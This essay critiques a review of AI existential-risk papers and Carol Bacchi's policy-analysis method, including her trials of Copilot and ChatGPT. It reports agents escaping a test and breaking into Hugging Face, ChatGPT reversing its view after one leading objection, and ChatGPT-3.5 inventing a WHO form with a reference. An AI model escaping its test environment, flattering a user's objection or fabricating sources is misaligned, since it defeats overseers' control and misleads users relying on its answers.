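Many of the 81 papers define AI by comparing it with people, often through games and benchmarks. A large share tie loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy, and tend to assume rather than argue that machines will acquire these. Calculations are very common. One paper puts the chance of artificial general intelligence "within the next few years" at 5 per cent, and another suggests that language agents could cut the chance of catastrophe from such a system to about 0.05 per cent. Bareis and colleagues think figures like these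 make guesses look precise. Almost none of the papers discuss the chips, investment, infrastructure and politics that any future AI will depend on. One exception is a paper by the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that physical limits on making chips will slow the growth that other writers assume.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible developments that policymakers must prioritize. They borrow the phrase, which refers to problems it would be nice to have. They recommend shifting attention from the worst possible outcomes to how AI is built into society now, including who owns it. They also provide a checklist for spotting doomsday narratives.

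Under Question 1, a proposal to shift attention implies that attention is in the wrong place, and that researchers who write about catastrophe and the officials who listen to them have to change.

The recommendation depends on several assumptions. One is that attention to a distant future "inevitably" takes resources from something else. Hoes and Gilardi found little sign of this in experiments with people reading headlines, and nobody has yet run a comparable test on legislators. Another is that the existential-risk agenda has captured American policy. Bareis and colleagues write that Vice President JD Vance's ties to two technology investors helped move that agenda to the centre of US policymaking. But Vance had set safety aside in his speech to the Paris summit, six months before they submitted their paper.

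They also assumed that papers in the two databases would contain careful arguments, but found that many didn't. They acknowledge that critics of existential risk seem to publish elsewhere. The better defenders of the idea may do so too. Even if all 81 papers argue badly, that shows only that their arguments fail to establish the danger. Calling the danger implausible is also an estimate of its probability, but one without a figure that anyone could dispute.

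The main silence concerns evidence that appeared in the sixteen months between the search and publication. Bareis and colleagues cite preprints from 2025 that criticize benchmarks and the pursuit of general intelligence. It is normal to use outside work to assess a set of papers, but the effect here is lopsided. Criticism could come from any source up to 2025, while the case for concern had to be in an indexed publication by September 2024.

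Bareis and colleagues could not have known that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents would leave a test and break into Hugging Face. Nobody has suggested that those agents were conscious or generally intelligent, so a system can get out of its operator's control without the properties they found speculative. Showing that machine sentience is speculative therefore does little to show that loss of control is. The break-in also supports part of their recommendation. It happened because one company built a test that didn't contain its agents, which is the sort of circumstance they want people to study. Their checklist would help less. It has more than a dozen questions about metaphors, tone, ownership and interests, and one about what a writer offers as proof that humanity has lost control, but none about what existing systems have already done.

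The criticism just made is also open to Step 7. It implies that the trouble with the paper is partly its date, and it presupposes that a break-in at a software company is evidence about human extinction, which is a large inference. Someone could then question that objection, and so on. Bacchi is aware of the complaint that this process never ends and leaves researchers too anxious to conclude anything. She answers that there is always more work to do, and quotes Foucault on "perpetual reproblematisation".

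That is fine as an attitude, but a researcher with a deadline needs to know when to stop. A sensible rule would be to stop when another round no longer changes her recommendation. Here the first round does change it, because an official shouldn't rely on this review to decide whether loss of control is plausible. The second round makes the break-in count for less, but an official still shouldn't rely on the review for that question.

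### Six questions for Copilot

A language model might look like the outsider that Step 7 lacks. Danson Zheng and Ian Hardy tried one in *Thinking the unthinkable* (2026), which Bacchi describes in detail in *"Engaging" with generative AI* (2026). Zheng had already analyzed a Chinese policy document on competency-based education, but he was unsure of his answer to Question 4, about silences, because he suspected he was just following the thinking behind the policy. So he asked Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, to apply the "six analytical questions" to the document.

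The most useful result came from translation. The policy is in Mandarin and Zheng worked with Copilot in English, so he saw phrases he normally read without pausing taken apart and reassembled. He concluded that Chinese policy language had regulated his thinking more than he had realized. Bacchi finds this promising and suggests that AI might join comparison, critical reading and group work as a way to approach Question 4. It isn't clear how much Copilot itself contributed, since a patient bilingual colleague, if one were available, might have had the same effect.

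Zheng and Hardy took their list of questions from Bacchi's 2012 article, where Step 7 was still unnumbered, so they asked for only six. Bacchi points out that they wanted to uncover Zheng's own deep assumptions but left out Step 7, the part of WPR designed to do that. Their check on Copilot was also weak. They asked it to explain WPR and were satisfied when the explanation matched Zheng's understanding, but a match can't reveal a gap that Zheng and Copilot share.

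### ChatGPT and the seventh question

Bacchi (2026) then tried the experiment herself, asking ChatGPT-5.5 on 18 May 2026 to apply "the seven questions" of WPR to the same Chinese policy, *suyang*. She thought it did a "superlative job" overall, and she was mainly interested in how it would handle Step 7.

ChatGPT's first analysis treated the policy as a way of governing students through competence. Under Step 7, it wrote that this framing might exaggerate control and underplay real educational aims, such as less rote learning, and it attributed the slant to the critical tradition behind the analysis. It then proposed that "a fairer analysis" would hold both possibilities together, gave an alternative reading in which the policy reconciles Chinese moral education with global reform, and called both readings plausible.

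Bacchi objected, asking whether calling both plausible didn't "ignore the political dimension of the issue". The reply accepted this as a fair criticism, then offered a "sharper version" in which the policy makes the student, the teacher and the purpose of school into political problems, rather than neutrally correcting exam-centred schooling.

Bacchi argues that ChatGPT turned an analysis of governing into a choice between interpretations. WPR examines how a policy governs people, so she sees no point in grading versions of the analysis as fairer, weaker or stronger. A researcher who stopped at ChatGPT's first answer would feel free to pick any reading they liked. Bacchi regards this balancing of interpretations as a political stance, because it leaves existing arrangements undisturbed while appearing to take no side. She also sees an "inherent conservative bias" in a system whose answers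 reflect the material available to it.

To explain what happened, Bacchi turns to an article by Louise Amoore and four colleagues in *Economy and Society*. "Politics of the prompt" (2026) treats the prompt, the instruction that a user types, as a technique of government in Foucault's broad sense. Part of the argument, as Bacchi reports it, is that users must put a problem in a form that suits the model to get a good answer, and that form limits what anyone can then know about the problem. Users also learn to elicit the behaviour they want, and some become "prompt engineers", a new kind of expert who adapts to what the machine requires through self-government. Nobody in this process has to ask whether the task was worth setting. On Bacchi's account, the politics of the answer in the *suyang* case changed because the prompt changed.

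That account fits the conversation, but it raises a difficulty for her diagnosis. Her second prompt was a leading question that contained the answer she preferred, and she writes of the reply, "I was very happy to hear it". The first answer was arguably the better self-problematization. It identified an assumption of critical policy studies, that policy ideals are mostly instruments of control, and said what that assumption hides. After she objected, this doubt gave way to the critical reading. She is right that "fairer" is the wrong word, since the step is meant to uncover hidden assumptions, not to achieve balance. But her prompt presupposes that a proper WPR analysis will be critical of the policy, and an analyst should be able to use Step 7 to question that.

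### What one conversation can show

The trial shows that ChatGPT-5.5 can produce a Step 7 passage with some content, and that its conclusion can change after a single objection. It can't show how often either happens. It also can't show that the objection was correct, because a system that tends to agree with its users would have accepted a bad objection too.

Suppose ChatGPT accepts 95 of every 100 sound objections and 90 of every 100 unsound ones (the figures are invented). Its acceptance then multiplies the odds that an objection is sound by 95/90, or about 1.06. A user who thought an objection was 50 per cent likely to be sound should raise that to about 51 per cent.

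A better test would put the opposite objection in a new conversation, for instance that the analysis exaggerates state control and ignores what teachers wanted. If ChatGPT called that a fair criticism too, its agreement would carry almost no information. The test would have to repeat both versions perhaps twenty times, since the same prompt can produce different answers. Brookings' *The politics of AI* took similar precautions in April 2023, running each query in a new session and checking whether the order of paired questions mattered. These precautions still apply, although the models it tested are long out of date.

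In *Challenging ChatGPT*, Bacchi (2023) had already found that ChatGPT-3.5's answers changed with her questions. She asked how current policies represent childhood obesity and received a list dominated by healthy eating, exercise and public awareness. When she then asked about poverty and fast-food advertising, the answer was that current policies recognize both and include limits on advertising to children. The policies had not changed, so either the first answer left out a good deal or the second made these measures sound more common than they were. Finding out which would require looking up the policies.

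She concluded that ChatGPT's answers leaned towards neoliberalism, whereas Brookings had found that they often leaned left. The two studies asked about different issues, so both may be right. But part of the disagreement comes from where the reader places the political centre, and a language model can't decide that for her.

### Checking a reading

A human analyst working alone on a document she chose herself has many of the same weaknesses as a single conversation with a machine. Researchers in other fields have ordinary ways of dealing with these weaknesses.

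The simplest check on an analyst's reading is to have two people analyse the same text separately. Suppose a bill contains 20 proposals, and each analyst decides whether a proposal mainly requires developers or the government to change. Each assigns 12 to developers and 8 to the government, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80 per cent. If they had assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would still have agreed on 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52 per cent, on average. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, compares the actual agreement with this baseline: (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) = 0.58. That is moderate agreement, and the analysts could then discuss the four proposals they labelled differently.

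Bacchi (2025), in *Key distinctions between WPR and RTA*, would probably dislike the arithmetic. She writes that WPR questions the whole idea of "evidence", and she suspects that research students turn to coding because they are under pressure to look rigorous. She has a point about Questions 2 and 4, because two analysts who find different silences may both have found something. But for Question 1, she says that an analyst can "work backwards" from a proposal to the problem it implies, and that claim would be doubtful if competent readers regularly arrived at different problems. Of the two WPR studies of the European Commission's AI papers, one found two problems and the other found eight. This is a mild cause for concern, though the studies didn't read an identical set of documents.

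Two analysts with the same training may also agree because they share the same blind spots. Bareis and colleagues had at least two of the three authors read each paper, which guards against carelessness but does little to correct a shared outlook. Bacchi describes a project that addressed this with two groups, one drawing on academic and professional expertise and the other on personal experience of the issue. For a law on hiring software, the second group could be people whom such software had rejected.

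Setting rules before reading would limit the analyst's freedom in choosing proposals. She might, for example, treat every sentence in a statute that contains "shall" as a proposal and record the preamble separately. This would miss some of what Bacchi counts as a proposal, such as a stated vision of the future, but readers would know what the analyst had looked at and could object to what she left out.

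Bacchi praises a study by Stoor and colleagues that comes close to this. They took 40 texts on preventing suicide among the Sámi, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, and worked back from the proposals to one problem representation for each text. They then sorted the 40 by where each text located the shortcoming:

- individuals: 5
- relationships: 15
- community and culture: 3
- society: 14
- health systems: 3

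They also published the underlying material so that others could group it differently, which can change the main finding. With five categories, relationships rank first. If a reader merges these into two, with individuals and relationships in one and everything else in the other, the texts split evenly, 20 to 20, and a headline about troubled families would no longer fit.

The remaining check is to look for passages that contradict the reading. The analyst writes down what would count against her conclusion and then searches for it, or better, asks someone who disagrees with her to search. The second analyst thought that the accord's signers represented regulation as the problem, but the signers also said that it might make sense to turn the accord's steps into law later. She could reply that this remark doesn't commit them to anything, but she would still have to weaken her claim or find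 better support for it.

Language models suit this task better than they suit Step 7, because the user can verify what they find. In June 2023 Bacchi got an answer from ChatGPT-3.5 that described a World Health Organization form for recording the social causes of deaths and gave a reference for it. The form did not exist, and she caught the error only because she had spent months on the subject. But anyone can check a model's quotations against an open document in seconds. A passage the model missed is much harder to notice, so a search that finds nothing is weak support for a reading, especially if the person who wrote the prompt was hoping for that result.
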